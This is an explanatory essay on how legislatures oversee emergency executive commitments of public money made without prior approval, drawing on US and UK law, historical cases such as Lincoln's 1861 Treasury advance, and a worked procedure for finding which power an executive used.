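# Oversight of Emergency Executive Authority to Commit Funds Without Prior Legislative Approval

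## How legislatures control spending, and the gap that emergencies open

Emergency executive spending happens when a president, a minister or their officials commit public money, property or credit before the legislature has approved it. Constitutions usually require the legislature to vote first, but many let the executive act before the vote in an emergency, on the reasoning that the response to an invasion or an epidemic cannot wait. The people who oversee these commitments (committee members, auditors, judges, sometimes journalists) tend to start their review after the contract has been made. How much they can still change depends on how spending works in ordinary times.

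### Why the legislature holds the purse

A legislature's control over raising and spending public money is commonly called the "power of the purse". Stiff (2020), in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, a study for Congress's research staff, traces the American form of this power to English disputes. Before 1688, English kings could spend their hereditary income with little interference from Parliament. Charles I wanted more, and his judges advised him that in times of peril he could levy "ship-money", a tax for building and manning warships, on his own authority, even in inland counties where no earlier king had asked for it. They also held that nobody could review his use of the power. In the Bill of Rights of 1689, Parliament declared it illegal to raise money for the Crown without a parliamentary grant. In France, by contrast, the Bourbon kings had permanent sources of revenue and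 ruled from 1614 to 1789 without summoning the Estates General, the national assembly.

The practical reason for the rule is that a ruler who has to ask for money has to call an assembly and hear its complaints. In the Federalist Papers, James Madison called the power over the purse "the most complete and effectual weapon" a constitution could give the people's representatives.

Under the US Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". An appropriation is a law that lets the executive use a stated amount of public money for a stated purpose and period. The Congressional Research Service, in *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending* (2025), reads the Supreme Court's cases to mean that no executive power, constitutional or statutory, can direct money out of the Treasury without an appropriation. A president may therefore have the authority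 to command an army in an emergency but not to pay it without an appropriation.

### One sum, from vote to audit

Suppose Congress votes $100 million for field hospitals and gives the agency one fiscal year to use it. The agency may then commit the government to spending up to that amount for that purpose, but cash leaves the Treasury only later, when the agency draws on it.

Next, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, releases the money in portions, a step called apportionment. It might release $25 million a quarter so that the agency cannot spend the whole year's money by spring.

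In the second month, the agency signs a contract for $20 million of tents. Signing the contract is the obligation, the act that legally binds the government to pay. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending and issues legal decisions for Congress, uses household examples to explain obligations in its manual, *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006). If a dentist treats your tooth and you go home without anyone mentioning money, you still owe the bill.

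A contract is the most obvious way to incur an obligation, but GAO also counts any legal duty that could become a debt through the other party's actions, beyond the government's control. In 2003 it applied that test to AmeriCorps, a national service programme whose managers argued that they owed nothing towards participants' education awards until those participants enrolled. GAO concluded that the managers had bound the government when they signed grants allowing a set number of people to enrol, even though they could change or suspend those grants.

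Officials then record the obligation against the appropriation, with documents to support the entry. The entry is only evidence, and what the government owes does not depend on what they recorded. An auditor who reads only the ledger can therefore miss a binding commitment. Congress set standards by statute for recording obligations in 1954, after its committees had regularly received two or three different sets of figures for the same date.

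The Treasury pays when goods such as tents arrive, perhaps in the following fiscal year, and by then the appropriation may have expired. For five years after it expires, the agency may still use it to pay for commitments made before then, but may not make new ones, according to a Congressional Research Service study of the 2025 government shutdown. Audit is the last stage of control. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can investigate all receipt, disbursement and use of public money, and judges and officials often consult its decisions but do not have to follow them. Stiff notes that the executive has historically not considered itself bound by GAO's opinions and that the courts have the final word.

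The legislature loses control at the obligation step. Until the agency signs, Congress can pass a law that cuts the $20 million, moves it or attaches conditions to it. After the agency signs, that money is no longer free for other uses, and the supplier may have a right to payment that a court will enforce. The agency can usually cancel a procurement contract for its own convenience, but cancelling also costs money. By the payment date, the legislature can only honour the debt or default on it. Overseers who look for problems in the Treasury's outgoing payments will therefore find them months too late.

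An official's signature has to rest on some legal authority, and without any it may bind nobody. Shortly before the Civil War, and before army contractors had delivered anything, Secretary of War John B. Floyd signed his acceptance on drafts they had drawn on him, in effect promising that the government would pay them later. The U.S. Supreme Court held the promises void because no law let an officer lend the government's credit in that way. The holders of the drafts bore the loss.

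### Committing first and asking afterwards

Some American agencies exploited this weakness. As late as the years after the Civil War, GAO recounts, they would spend a full year's appropriation in the first few months, keep incurring obligations, and then ask Congress for the difference. Congress felt it had no choice but to provide the money, because the suppliers had done their part and had at least a moral right to payment. A shortfall that an agency creates by committing money first, leaving the legislature little choice but to fund it, is called a coercive deficiency.

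In a hypothetical case, a legislature votes $120 million to run a coastguard for the calendar year, and the coastguard commits all of it by the end of June. In July it signs another $40 million of contracts that no appropriation covers. By September, suppliers have delivered $25 million of fuel and parts, and cancelling the other $15 million of orders would cost $5 million in charges. The minister now asks the legislature for $40 million. In June, the legislature could have decided on the whole amount. Refusing now would save only $10 million, because $30 million of bills would remain, and the ships would stop sailing.

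Congress's remedy was the Antideficiency Act, whose earliest provision dates from July 1870. A 1961 Senate document reproduced by GAO describes that provision as designed solely to prevent spending above the amount appropriated. But the original wording, which Saturno quotes in conference slides on fiscal control, also prohibited contracts for future payment in excess of appropriations. Congress evidently understood from the start that controlling spending required limits on contracts. Amendments in 1905 and 1906 added more specific prohibitions on obligations and required appropriations to be spread over the year, a process OMB now supervises.

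The current rule is in title 31 of the US Code, reproduced in govinfo's *Limitations on expending and obligating amounts*. Federal officers and employees may not spend or obligate more than the amount available in an appropriation, or commit the government to pay before Congress has made an appropriation, unless a law authorises it. Emergency powers rely on that last exception. Officials who break the rule face discipline and, if they do so wilfully, prosecution.

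Under the Antideficiency Act, officials break the law when they commit the government to spending without the necessary funds, even if the money is there by the time the bill is due, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised up to $10 billion in loan guarantees for airlines. The funds behind them would become available only once the president had sent Congress a request designating the amount as an emergency requirement. The Office of Management and Budget released funds, and the board in charge of the guarantees obligated them, before the president had sent that request. GAO found in 2002 that both had violated the Act, even though the emergency was beyond dispute and Congress had already agreed to help.

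The Act has not ended deficiencies. Between 1969 and 1972 the Navy overspent its personnel appropriation by nearly $110 million, and GAO traced the overspending to a split between the people who could create obligations and the people responsible for controlling them. Around November 1975 the Army discovered that it had overcommitted four procurement accounts by more than $160 million, and it stopped paying some 900 contractors. The Army could not use the current year's money for earlier years' debts. It could cancel some contracts, but Congress would also have to vote money for the cancellations unless enough remained in the accounts. GAO did not think the Navy's overspending was a scheme, and it attributed the Army's to various causes. Congress was still in the same position as the legislature in the coastguard example.

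A president can also pressure Congress into funding an action without breaking the Act. Theodore Roosevelt describes an example in his autobiography (Standard Ebooks edition). When he decided to send sixteen battleships from the Atlantic to the Pacific, the head of the Senate Committee on Naval Affairs announced that the fleet could not go because Congress would refuse the money. Roosevelt replied that he had enough to get the ships there, and that if Congress would not pay to bring them back, they could stay in the Pacific. "There was no further difficulty about the money," he wrote. This is Roosevelt's own account of a dispute he won, but if it is accurate, he obligated only the funds he already had for the outward voyage.

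### Two million dollars in April 1861

Nine years before the first antideficiency law, Abraham Lincoln committed public money without an appropriation. His *Special Message* to Congress of 26 May 1862 gives the fullest account.

After Confederate forces bombarded Fort Sumter on 12 April 1861, insurgents obstructed the roads into Washington, stopped the mails and cut the telegraph. Congress had adjourned. On 20 April Lincoln met the heads of the departments at the Navy office and, with their unanimous agreement, issued several orders. He told the navy-yard commandants at Boston, Philadelphia and New York each to buy or charter five steamships and arm them. He directed Simon Cameron, the Secretary of War, to authorise the governor of New York and a private citizen named Alexander Cummings to arrange the transport of troops and munitions. He also had the Treasury advance $2 million to three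 New Yorkers, John Dix, George Opdyke and Richard Blatchford, to pay for the military and naval measures. They gave no security, and Lincoln required only that they work unpaid and report their transactions "when duly called upon".

He defended the measures as necessary, writing that there was no time to convene Congress and that the departments held so many disloyal people that he could not safely work through officials alone. He conceded that some of the measures were "without any authority of law", but believed that together they had saved the government from overthrow. He added that he was not aware of a single dollar lost or wasted.

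The route the orders took supports Lincoln's claim that the capital was cut off, since they had to travel by private messenger, inland across Pennsylvania and Ohio and over the northern lakes. His claim about Congress is weaker. Currie (2006) points out in *The Civil War Congress* that Lincoln summoned it for 4 July, nearly three months after Sumter. Distances were long and some states had not yet elected their members, but the delay also gave him more time to direct the war before Congress could intervene. His message contains no accounts, so readers had only his word about the money.

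Congress responded in two stages, neither of which dealt directly with the $2 million. When it met in July 1861, with the advance still undisclosed, Lincoln asked it to ratify his enlargement of the army and navy. On 6 August Congress added a clause to a soldiers' pay bill that approved all the president's acts and orders since 4 March "respecting the army and navy" and made them as valid as if Congress had authorised them beforehand. One could argue that those words cover a Treasury advance for military purposes, but if so, Congress approved the advance without knowing about it.

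The second stage was a censure on 30 April 1862, when the House condemned Cameron, who had already left office, for giving Cummings control of large sums and unrestricted authority to buy supplies, with no guarantee of faithful performance. McKelvey's *U.S. House censures former Secretary of War Simon Cameron* gives the vote as 80 to 45 and records an allegation that Cummings spent about $21,000 on personal purchases, which seems to conflict with Lincoln's assurance. A companion resolution criticized the purchase of ships through an agent named Morgan, whom the sellers paid in proportion to the price. The House rejected it by 72 votes to 45, as The Burlington Weekly Hawk-Eye, an Iowa newspaper, reported on 10 May 1862.

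Lincoln replied to the censure in a message telling Congress that he and the whole cabinet were at least equally responsible. In making that point, he described the Treasury advance, thirteen months after he had ordered it. The censure expressed disapproval but did not oblige Dix, Opdyke and Blatchford to account for anything.

### What each side has right

Lincoln's message contains most of the arguments for emergency powers: an attack moves faster than a legislature, the legislature may be in recess, and a public debate about where to send arms would reveal the plans to the enemy. The recess argument is weaker now than when members had to cross a continent without a railway. But a legislature that is able to vote may still fail to agree. During the 42-day US shutdown that began on 1 October 2025, the appropriation for military pay had lapsed. President Trump called the prospect of unpaid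 troops an unacceptable threat to readiness and ordered the Pentagon to pay them from other available funds, reportedly research and development balances. The Congressional Research Service found that part of the legal reasoning appeared to be novel.

Legal scholars disagree about whether a president has any emergency power to commit funds without a statute. Stiff contrasts Kate Stith's 1988 argument that all spending requires an appropriation with J. Gregory Sidak's reply a year later that a president may incur claims on the Treasury to the extent minimally necessary to perform constitutional duties. Sidak's view still requires somebody to judge what is necessary, which leaves it open to the objection about invented emergencies. Charles I's judges let the king decide whether there was peril, and an executive who wants money has an obvious motive to declare an emergency if he can make that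 decision himself.

The other objection is that emergency action can be hard to reverse by the time the legislature votes. In 1861 Senator John Breckinridge of Kentucky protested that approving Lincoln's acts afterwards amounted to amending the Constitution. Senator Lot Morrill of Maine answered that Congress could approve later whatever it could have authorised in advance. Currie sides with Morrill, since the law has long allowed a principal to adopt what an agent did without permission. That seems right as law, but it does not answer the historian James Randall, whom Currie also quotes. Randall complained in 1926 that presidents presented Congress with "an accomplished fact" once a measure was past recall. His concern was how much choice remains when the legislature votes, and the coastguard's $10 million out of $40 million is one way to measure that.

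An emergency commitment is easiest to defend when it is no larger than the government needs until the legislature can meet, and when the executive discloses it on the day the legislature meets. Lincoln's advance may well have been small enough, but it fails on disclosure because Congress was in session by July 1861 and recess was no longer an excuse.

Compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models, is harder to see and count than ships or tents. It comes mainly from specialised AI chips in data centres, and buyers often order it by the accelerator-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. Deployment funding covers the licences, running costs, secure hosting and integration with existing systems needed to put those models to use.

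### The overseer's questions

Whatever the executive has committed, four questions need answers, and taking them in order saves work.

The power the executive used determines how much it could commit, for what purpose, and whom it had to notify. For the airline guarantees, identifying that power was enough to settle the matter.

To judge whether there was an emergency of the kind the power requires, an overseer needs the evidence officials had on the day they signed, which may differ considerably from the account they give a year later.

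Tracing emergency spending means following obligations as well as payments, and guarantees and goods as well as cash. The final recipients may also be private citizens who have to report only if someone asks.

How much of a commitment can still be undone depends on what the suppliers have already delivered, what the agency can still cancel and at what charge, and whether the signature bound the government at all.

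## Finding out which power the executive used

Announcements of emergency spending usually give an amount and a reason but often omit the law that allowed the spending. An overseer needs to identify that law first, because it determines whether the legislature has to vote on the money. If a British department buys £50 million of vaccines with an advance from the Contingencies Fund, Parliament has to vote on the money, normally within the same financial year. If the US Treasury Secretary lends a foreign government $2 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, Congress may never vote on it.

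Executives have five main ways to make a commitment before the legislature approves it. They can sign contracts without an appropriation, draw on a standing fund, move money the legislature approved for another purpose, hand over property the government already owns, or waive a legislative review that would delay a deal.

The executive can make the same kind of commitment under different powers, so the form of a commitment does not show which power was used. After the 2001 attacks, the US government guaranteed airline loans under a conditional appropriation. In 2008, the Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds. Different officials could approve these two guarantees, and different limits applied.

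A declaration of emergency is also a poor guide to which power the executive used. A course outline, *Appropriations, Government Shutdowns, & Emergency Authority*, divides a typical emergency statute into a trigger and a scope. The National Emergencies Act covers the trigger, setting out how a president activates powers granted by other statutes, so an overseer still has to find the statute that supplied the money.

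### A procedure for classifying a commitment

Reviewers begin with the day an official signed the commitment, because later accounting entries can make it look as if an appropriation had covered it from the start.

1. Find out what the government promised or gave up on that day. If it gave up goods or services it already had, look for a power to hand over stock.
2. If it promised money, find the account to which the agency charged the promise. An account that belongs to a standing fund settles the matter.
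3. If the account holds an ordinary appropriation, compare the purchase with the wording of the appropriation and then with the agency's budget request. A purchase outside the wording needed a transfer. A purchase within the wording but outside the request was a reprogramming.
4. If no account had enough money for that purpose on that day, the agency obligated ahead of appropriation. Look for the statute that let it do so, and if there is none, treat the commitment as unlawful until somebody shows otherwise.
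5. Check separately whether the law required the executive to submit the deal to the legislature and wait. A waiver of that wait can accompany any of the other powers.

One transaction can rest on two powers, and then the overseer has to apply both sets of limits.

### Signing before there is an appropriation

The Feed and Forage Act of 1861 lets the Secretary of Defense sign contracts for clothing, food, forage, fuel, quarters, transport or medical supplies without an adequate appropriation. The Secretary of Homeland Security has the same power for the Coast Guard when it is not operating as part of the Navy. A related provision covers the cost of putting more troops on active duty than Congress has funded.

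The Feed and Forage Act has no dollar limit, but it covers only listed supplies, and contracts may not exceed "the necessities of the current year". The requirement that there be an emergency comes from the Defense Department's financial regulations, not the Act, and the department can change those regulations without asking Congress. The Secretary must tell Congress immediately on using the power and report the estimated obligations every quarter. No one is paid until Congress appropriates the money.

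The department obligated $1.6 billion under the Act in 1990, during the build-up to the Gulf War, and also relied on it in Vietnam and Haiti. It invoked the Act after the 1996 bombing of the Khobar Towers housing complex in Saudi Arabia but obligated nothing. It invoked the Act again on 11 September 2001, but Congress passed an appropriation before the department had used the authority. An invocation is therefore weak evidence that the department committed money, and the quarterly report is the document to ask for.

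The Feed and Forage Act's bar on payment gives Congress less control than one might expect. The Act works much like what GAO calls contract authority, which is permission to sign binding contracts before an appropriation exists. It therefore amounts to a lawful coercive deficiency, limited to the supplies it lists.

The Act's reach is disputed. In 2006 Dennis Kucinich, a member of Congress who opposed the Iraq War, wrote that a president could use the Act to continue the war even if Congress withheld the funds. Others answered that it cannot override Congress's decision to end an operation. The second reading seems better, since the Act excuses the lack of an adequate appropriation but nothing in it lifts an express prohibition. But a president who took Kucinich's reading could incur a year's bills for fuel and food before a court settled the question.

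Civilian agencies have a narrower power. The Antideficiency Act bars officials from accepting voluntary services, or employing people beyond what the law authorises, except in "emergencies involving the safety of human life or the protection of property". In 1990 Congress excluded regular government functions from this exception unless suspending them would imminently threaten life or property. Agencies decide which activities qualify, using OMB guidance based on Justice Department advice. The exception has no dollar limit or notice rule of its own, and people who work under it are paid after Congress appropriates the money.

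Its wording is about people's services, so it applies more easily to the work of a prison guard or an air traffic controller than to the purchase of equipment. An agency that relies on it for a large purchase of goods should have a written legal opinion, and an overseer should ask for it. The course outline also lists an exception for spending necessary to the president's constitutional functions. That exception deserves more suspicion because its limits depend on how broadly a president's lawyers read the Constitution.

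During a shutdown, the executive lawfully spends money appropriated earlier while also committing funds ahead of appropriation. When appropriations lapsed on 1 October 2025, the Defense Department still had $382.4 billion in unobligated funds from earlier years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. It could keep signing contracts against that money for the purposes Congress had specified. It may also have incurred obligations for "excepted" activities with no appropriation. The two kinds of contract would look the same from outside and can be told apart only by the account used.

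Section 105 of the law the U.S. Congress passed to end the lapse is an example of the later vote. In one sentence, it makes the new appropriations cover all obligations incurred for any project during the period for which the law funds that project. Much as in August 1861, Congress did not list what it was accepting, so an overseer who wants a list has to assemble one from the agencies' records.

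Britain has no close equivalent of the Feed and Forage Act and relies instead on written directions from ministers to officials. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's use of money. This officer needs a ministerial direction before going ahead with a proposal that does not meet the required standards. HM Treasury's *Spending in a Crisis* (2026) describes two emergencies in which departments may need one: when a crisis comes too late in the financial year for a further vote, and when spending cannot wait for the legislation that would authorise it. A direction must specify the spending it covers, applies only to officials in the minister's own department, and does not make an unlawful act lawful.

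If the department then spends more than Parliament voted, it needs an Excess Vote. MPs normally receive that request in January or February, about ten months after the financial year ends. By then, a ministerial direction may be the only contemporary record of who decided to spend the money and why.

### Drawing on a standing fund

A contingency fund lets the executive spend money without a prior vote. Whether a vote is needed afterwards depends on the fund's design, and the British and American funds differ on this point.

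The UK Contingencies Fund, which dates from 1862, makes repayable cash advances to departments for urgent services that Parliament has not yet funded. A 1974 Act limits its capital to 2% of the previous year's authorised supply expenditure, the cash that Parliament voted to departments. In 2025-26 the limit was £17.1 billion, according to HM Treasury's *Contingencies Fund Account 2025-26* (2026), and the fund advanced £4.5 billion to ten bodies, all of which repaid within the year.

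Civil servants approve the advances. The Estimates Clerk approves most, but the fund's accounting officer, a senior Treasury official, must approve any that are for new services or are novel or contentious. HM Treasury's *Supply Estimates* (2026), the manual that departments follow, sets two tests. The spending must be urgent in the public interest, and if it needs new legislation, that legislation must be nearly certain to pass. In that case, no advance can go out until the Commons has approved the bill's principle at second reading.

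The manual also rules out a tactic familiar from coercive deficiencies. A department cannot show urgency by citing a commitment a minister has already made, or use an advance to legitimise spending from before it applied.

A department must normally notify Parliament by a written ministerial statement before the advance, but can do so afterwards if the need is too urgent or Parliament is in recess. Parliament must then vote the money in a later Estimate, the document in which the government asks for a department's funds, so that the department can repay the fund. Advances against a body's own expected income are an exception and need no statement. They made up £2.0 billion of the £4.5 billion advanced in 2025-26, mostly for the National Health Service pension scheme, so the total is a poor measure of emergency spending.

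Ministers also talk about "the Reserve", which journalists easily confuse with the Contingencies Fund. The Reserve is an unallocated part of the government's budget. A claim on it raises a department's spending limit but provides no cash or parliamentary authority to spend. An advance from the Contingencies Fund provides cash but doesn't change the limit, so a department responding to a crisis may need both.

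The 2% limit was too small for the pandemic. The fund had advanced a few billion pounds a year between 2010 and 2019, according to the House of Commons Library's *Government Bills introduced each session by department*. The *Contingencies Fund Act 2020*, which became law on 25 March that year, raised the limit to 50% for one year. In Parallel Parliament's *All 5 contributions to the Contingencies Fund Act 2020*, the minister presenting the bill put the ordinary limit at £10.6 billion and the new one at about £266 billion. In 2021 Parliament set the limit at 12%, or about £105 billion, again for one year.

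Emergency spending in one year raises the next year's limit without anybody proposing to raise it, because the limit is a percentage of the previous year's authorised supply expenditure. If 50% was £266 billion, that expenditure was about £532 billion in the year before the pandemic. If 12% was £105 billion, it was about £875 billion a year later. The ordinary 2% limit on the larger sum would have been £17.5 billion. The present limit is still about 60% above the one ministers called inadequate in 2020.

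In 2021, MPs who wanted more control proposed a new accountability clause. In Hansard's *Contingencies Fund (No. 2) Bill Debate* (2021), Jesse Norman, the Financial Secretary to the Treasury, answered that the clause was unnecessary because the bill only allowed advances on spending that Parliament would still vote on. He was right about the law, but by the time of that vote MPs may have little more room to refuse than the legislature in the coastguard example.

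No such vote applies to the US Exchange Stabilization Fund. Congress created the fund in 1934 to steady the dollar's exchange rate, using $2 billion from the dollar's devaluation. In 1976 it removed the exchange-rate purpose from the statute. The Treasury Secretary, with the president's approval, may now deal in gold, foreign exchange and other instruments of credit and securities. The fund keeps its own earnings and is outside annual appropriations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2026), Congress has set no overall limit on the fund's size and learns about most operations from monthly and annual reports.

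In practice, the Treasury can commit only what the fund holds or can turn into dollars. In February 2026 the fund had $23.5 billion in Treasury securities and $4.3 billion in foreign currencies and securities. It also held about $175 billion in special drawing rights, a reserve asset created by the International Monetary Fund. The Treasury could exchange these for dollars at the Federal Reserve, so an overseer who looks only at the liquid assets will underestimate how much a Treasury Secretary could commit.

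The other limit, in place since 1977, is that a loan or credit to a foreign government may not run for more than six months in any twelve-month period unless the president notifies Congress of "unique or exigent circumstances". Presidents sent such notices for Mexico in 1982 and 1995 and for Brazil in 1998. The 1995 support for Mexico, after the collapse of the peso, was the fund's largest credit operation with a foreign government, adjusted for inflation.

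The next largest came in October 2025, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a $20 billion currency swap with Argentina's central bank, shortly before Argentina's legislative elections. The Treasury agreed to buy pesos with dollars, which Argentina could use to support its currency. The fund's liquid assets had stood at about $35 billion the month before, so the swap could have tied up more than half of them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Financial Support to Argentina* (2025) records that neither government published the terms, including how long the swap would last.

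Argentina drew $2.5 billion in October and repaid it in December, well within six months, but the swap line was still open in February 2026. It is hard to judge whether an open but unused line counts towards the six months without reading the agreement, which members of Congress had trouble obtaining. Bloomberg Law's *Senate Democrats Ask Bessent for Details on Argentina Swap Line* (2025) reported that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jeanne Shaheen told Bessent in a letter on 17 December that the administration had not briefed Congress on the details, in either classified or unclassified form. In the letter, which is on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's website, they asked for the agreement, the safeguards for repayment and the records of direct peso purchases in October. The Treasury had also provided $872 million through a separate transaction in special drawing rights, so counting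 only the swap would understate the support.

Congress restricted the Exchange Stabilization Fund after the Treasury used it in the 2008 financial crisis. That September, investors tried to withdraw an estimated $250 billion from money market funds. The Treasury announced a guarantee without seeking specific authorisation, arguing that it would protect the value of the dollar. The guarantee paid out nothing and collected $1.2 billion in fees. Congress nevertheless banned similar guarantees, and had to lift the ban temporarily in 2020. Members have since introduced bills to stop the fund supporting Argentina. The argument against restricting the fund is that the Treasury may need to act quickly, as it did in 2008. That argument is weaker for a loan with secret terms, since telling a committee in confidence would not have delayed it much.

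### Moving money that Congress voted for something else

In US law, a transfer moves money from one appropriation to another, such as from a salaries account to a research account. An agency may make a transfer only if a statute allows it. A reprogramming moves money between purposes within a single appropriation, such as from one laboratory to another within the research account. An agency is generally free to reprogram unless a statute restricts it.

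Agencies have an incentive to describe a transfer as a reprogramming. In 1992 GAO considered a case in which the United States Information Agency wanted to obligate $4.6 million for an exhibition. Its salaries and expenses appropriation could pay for exhibitions but had too little left, so the agency used its radio construction appropriation and called this a reprogramming. GAO rejected the label because Congress had not made the radio money available for exhibitions, and the agency had no authority to transfer it. The order to pay troops during the 2025 shutdown, reportedly from research and development balances, raises the same question about a far larger sum.

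Reprogramming is harder to detect than a transfer. Each appropriation is a separate paragraph in an act, so anyone can see when money moves from one to another. The divisions within an appropriation are usually not in the act, so GAO finds them in the agency's budget request, the president's budget and committee reports. For 2012 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, received one lump sum, and its request had included an item for an Office of Proceedings. Spending that item's money on other functions would be a reprogramming, but the act never mentioned the office, so an overseer would need the budget request to detect it.

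No single rule governs notice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025) gives the example of the Department of Homeland Security, which in 2023 had to tell the House and Senate appropriations committees at least 15 days before using reprogrammed money to create or abolish a programme, or to increase one by more than $5 million or 10%, whichever was less. Statutes that allow transfers commonly cap them at a dollar amount or a percentage of the account. Transferred money keeps its original restrictions unless a statute provides otherwise. GAO refused to let the Library of Congress hold on to other agencies' one-year money by keeping it in a fund with no time limit.

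Neither a transfer nor a reprogramming needs a later vote, because Congress has already appropriated the money. The Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* made statutory requirements for committee approval invalid, though many agencies still follow such procedures informally. An agency that ignores an informal arrangement breaks no law but risks cuts to its next budget.

Moving money between programmes is the least dramatic of these powers, but it can be the hardest to reverse. The troops or contractors receive the money, and staff of the programme that lost it may not notice for months. When the executive uses the Feed and Forage Act, Congress at least has to vote on the funding afterwards.

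### Handing over stock and waiving review

A government can help an ally or a city without paying anyone by giving it things the government already has, which lawyers call an in-kind transfer. The best-known American version is the weapons drawdown, in which the president sends military stock abroad after notifying Congress. The standing annual limit for military emergencies is $100 million, which Congress has at times raised into the billions. Congress doesn't have to vote on the handover, but it does have to approve money to replace the stock, so an overseer should look for that request in a later budget.

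British civil authorities can ask the Ministry of Defence for help in an emergency, such as soldiers to build a hospital. The ministry normally has to charge for this, often at marginal cost early on and full cost later. HM Treasury explains that defence ministers may, with its consent, reduce or waive the charge in the national interest. When they waive it, part of the cost of the emergency stays in the defence budget, and the department that received the help has no bill to show an auditor.

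A waiver of review is different because it need not involve public money. US law generally requires the executive to notify Congress of a large arms sale and wait, usually 30 days, before offering it. The president can skip the wait by certifying that an emergency requires the sale. The certification still goes to Congress, but the sale can be of any value and no later vote follows. The buyer often pays, so the government is committing its approval rather than money, and Congress loses the weeks in which it might have objected. If American aid is paying for the weapons, the overseer also has to trace the power used to provide the aid.

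### The powers compared

| Power | Who decides | Limit | Who hears, and when | Later vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed and Forage Act (US) | Secretary of Defense, or of Homeland Security for the Coast Guard | Listed supplies for the current year; no dollar limit | Congress, immediately and then quarterly | Yes, before payment |
| Antideficiency Act emergency exception (US) | The agency, under OMB guidance | Imminent threat to life or property; no dollar limit | No notice rule of its own | Yes, before payment |
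| Contingencies Fund (UK) | Treasury officials | 2% of the previous year's authorised supply spending | Parliament, beforehand where possible | Yes, to repay the fund, except for advances against income |
| Exchange Stabilization Fund (US) | Treasury Secretary, with the president's approval | The fund's assets; six months for foreign loans unless the president notifies Congress | Congress, in monthly and annual reports | No |
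| Transfer (US) | The agency, if a statute allows | The amount or percentage in that statute | Whoever the statute names | No |
| Reprogramming (US) | The agency | The purposes of the appropriation and any statutory threshold | Committees, often beforehand | No |
| Weapons drawdown (US) | President | $100 million a year for military emergencies unless Congress raises it | Congress, beforehand | Only to replace the stock |
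| Arms-sale review waiver (US) | President | No limit on value | Congress, through the emergency certification | No |

### From a press release to a power

Suppose a US department announces on 3 March that it used "emergency authorities" to buy 300 generators for $90 million, to keep hospitals running after an ice storm on 24 February. The release does not say which statute authorized the spending. It may mention the Defense Production Act, which can put a government order ahead of a supplier's other customers, but that would not show where the money came from.

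The overseer should start with the contract record. USAspending.gov, the government's public spending website, lists federal contracts and account-level obligations. In this case the contract is dated 1 March, two days before the announcement. The overseer should then ask the department for the account symbol, a string of numbers and letters that identifies the agency responsible, the type of fund and the period in which the agency may obligate the money. Here the symbol belongs to the department's emergency preparedness appropriation for the current year, so the money did not come from a standing fund.

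The overseer next checks the appropriations act, in which Congress voted $200 million for "disaster preparedness and response". Generators for hospitals fit those words. If the symbol had led to an account for constructing the department's own offices, the overseer would have to look for authority to transfer the money, as in the radio construction case.

The account's quarterly budget execution report, Form SF-133, lists its resources and obligations. If the account had $120 million left on 1 March, the department did not commit money before Congress appropriated it. If it had $30 million left, the contract exceeded the available funds by $60 million, and the department would have to name a statute that allowed the excess. The Feed and Forage Act would not help a civilian department, and the Antideficiency Act exception would be hard to apply to 300 generators. A balance larger than Congress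 had voted would suggest that money had come from another account.

Suppose the $120 million was there. The department's budget justification, the detailed request it sent to the appropriations committees, lists $10 million for generators and $95 million for training. The department has therefore taken $80 million from other plans, most likely training, so the power it used is reprogramming. If the department works under rules like those for Homeland Security in 2023, the threshold for the generator programme is $1 million, since 10% of $10 million is less than $5 million. The committees should have had notice by 14 February, ten days before the storm.

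So the department could not have given the required notice and still signed on 1 March. The 2023 clause made money unavailable for a reprogramming above the threshold unless the notice had gone out in time. Unless another provision relaxed the rule, the department committed money it was not yet free to use, even if the ice storm was a real emergency. An overseer who started by asking whether there was an emergency would have missed this.

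OMB's apportionment documents can add detail, because their footnotes sometimes make money available only after a particular event. Congress required OMB to publish the documents within two business days of approval. OMB took the website down in March 2025, arguing that the documents were predecisional and could contain sensitive information. GAO disagreed because an apportionment legally binds the agency. A committee should therefore ask the agency for the apportionment in force on the day of signing, and not rely on the website alone.

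The power takes fewer steps to trace in the British case, where one ministerial statement identifies the power, the amount and the later vote. In January 2026 the Economic Secretary to the Treasury told Parliament that National Savings & Investments, the state savings bank, needed another £40 million for running costs and £69 million for capital (Rigby, 2026, *Contingencies Fund Advance*). The government would ask for approval in a supplementary Estimate, and a repayable cash advance from the Contingencies Fund would cover the £109 million of "urgent expenditure" in the meantime.

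The statement does not identify the category of advance. It omits the phrase "on this continuing service", which is part of the manual's standard wording for additional spending on an existing activity. The fund's accounts, which HM Treasury published five months later, in June, list the £109 million under existing services whose voted cash had run out. The word "urgent" is little help, because the manual prescribes it for every such statement, and the money was for a programme to modernise how the bank operates. To find out why the money could not wait, an MP would have to ask for the department's application to the Treasury. The application must explain the urgency and give the date by which the department needed the cash.

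## Judging whether there was an emergency

Once overseers know which power the executive used, they can check whether the facts met that power's conditions. Few laws define an emergency. Most set conditions instead, four of which recur in American, Australian and German law. The need must be unforeseen and urgent, the spending must be linked to it, and the authority must end after a limited time.

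The hospital generators show how each condition works. The ice storm came on 24 February, after Congress had voted the year's money, so officials could not have planned for it. Whether the purchase was urgent depends on the delivery date in the contract. If the supplier promised the generators within days, the department could not have waited for another appropriation, but if it promised them for September, the department probably could have waited. Whether the purchase was a response to the storm depends on where the generators went. If 200 of the 300 ended up at offices in a state the storm missed, the emergency accounts for only 100. A contract that let the department keep ordering generators for five years would also last longer than the emergency.

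An executive that stretches an emergency power can usually point to a real crisis. An overseer should therefore test each condition for using the power separately, rather than ask only whether there was a crisis.

### Urgent and unforeseen: Australia's postal survey

The Australian Parliament's main annual appropriation act includes A$295 million, called the Advance to the Finance Minister, for needs that the rest of the act does not cover. The minister can allocate this money if "satisfied" that a need is urgent and that the act leaves it out by mistake or because the spending was "unforeseen" when the bill went to Parliament.

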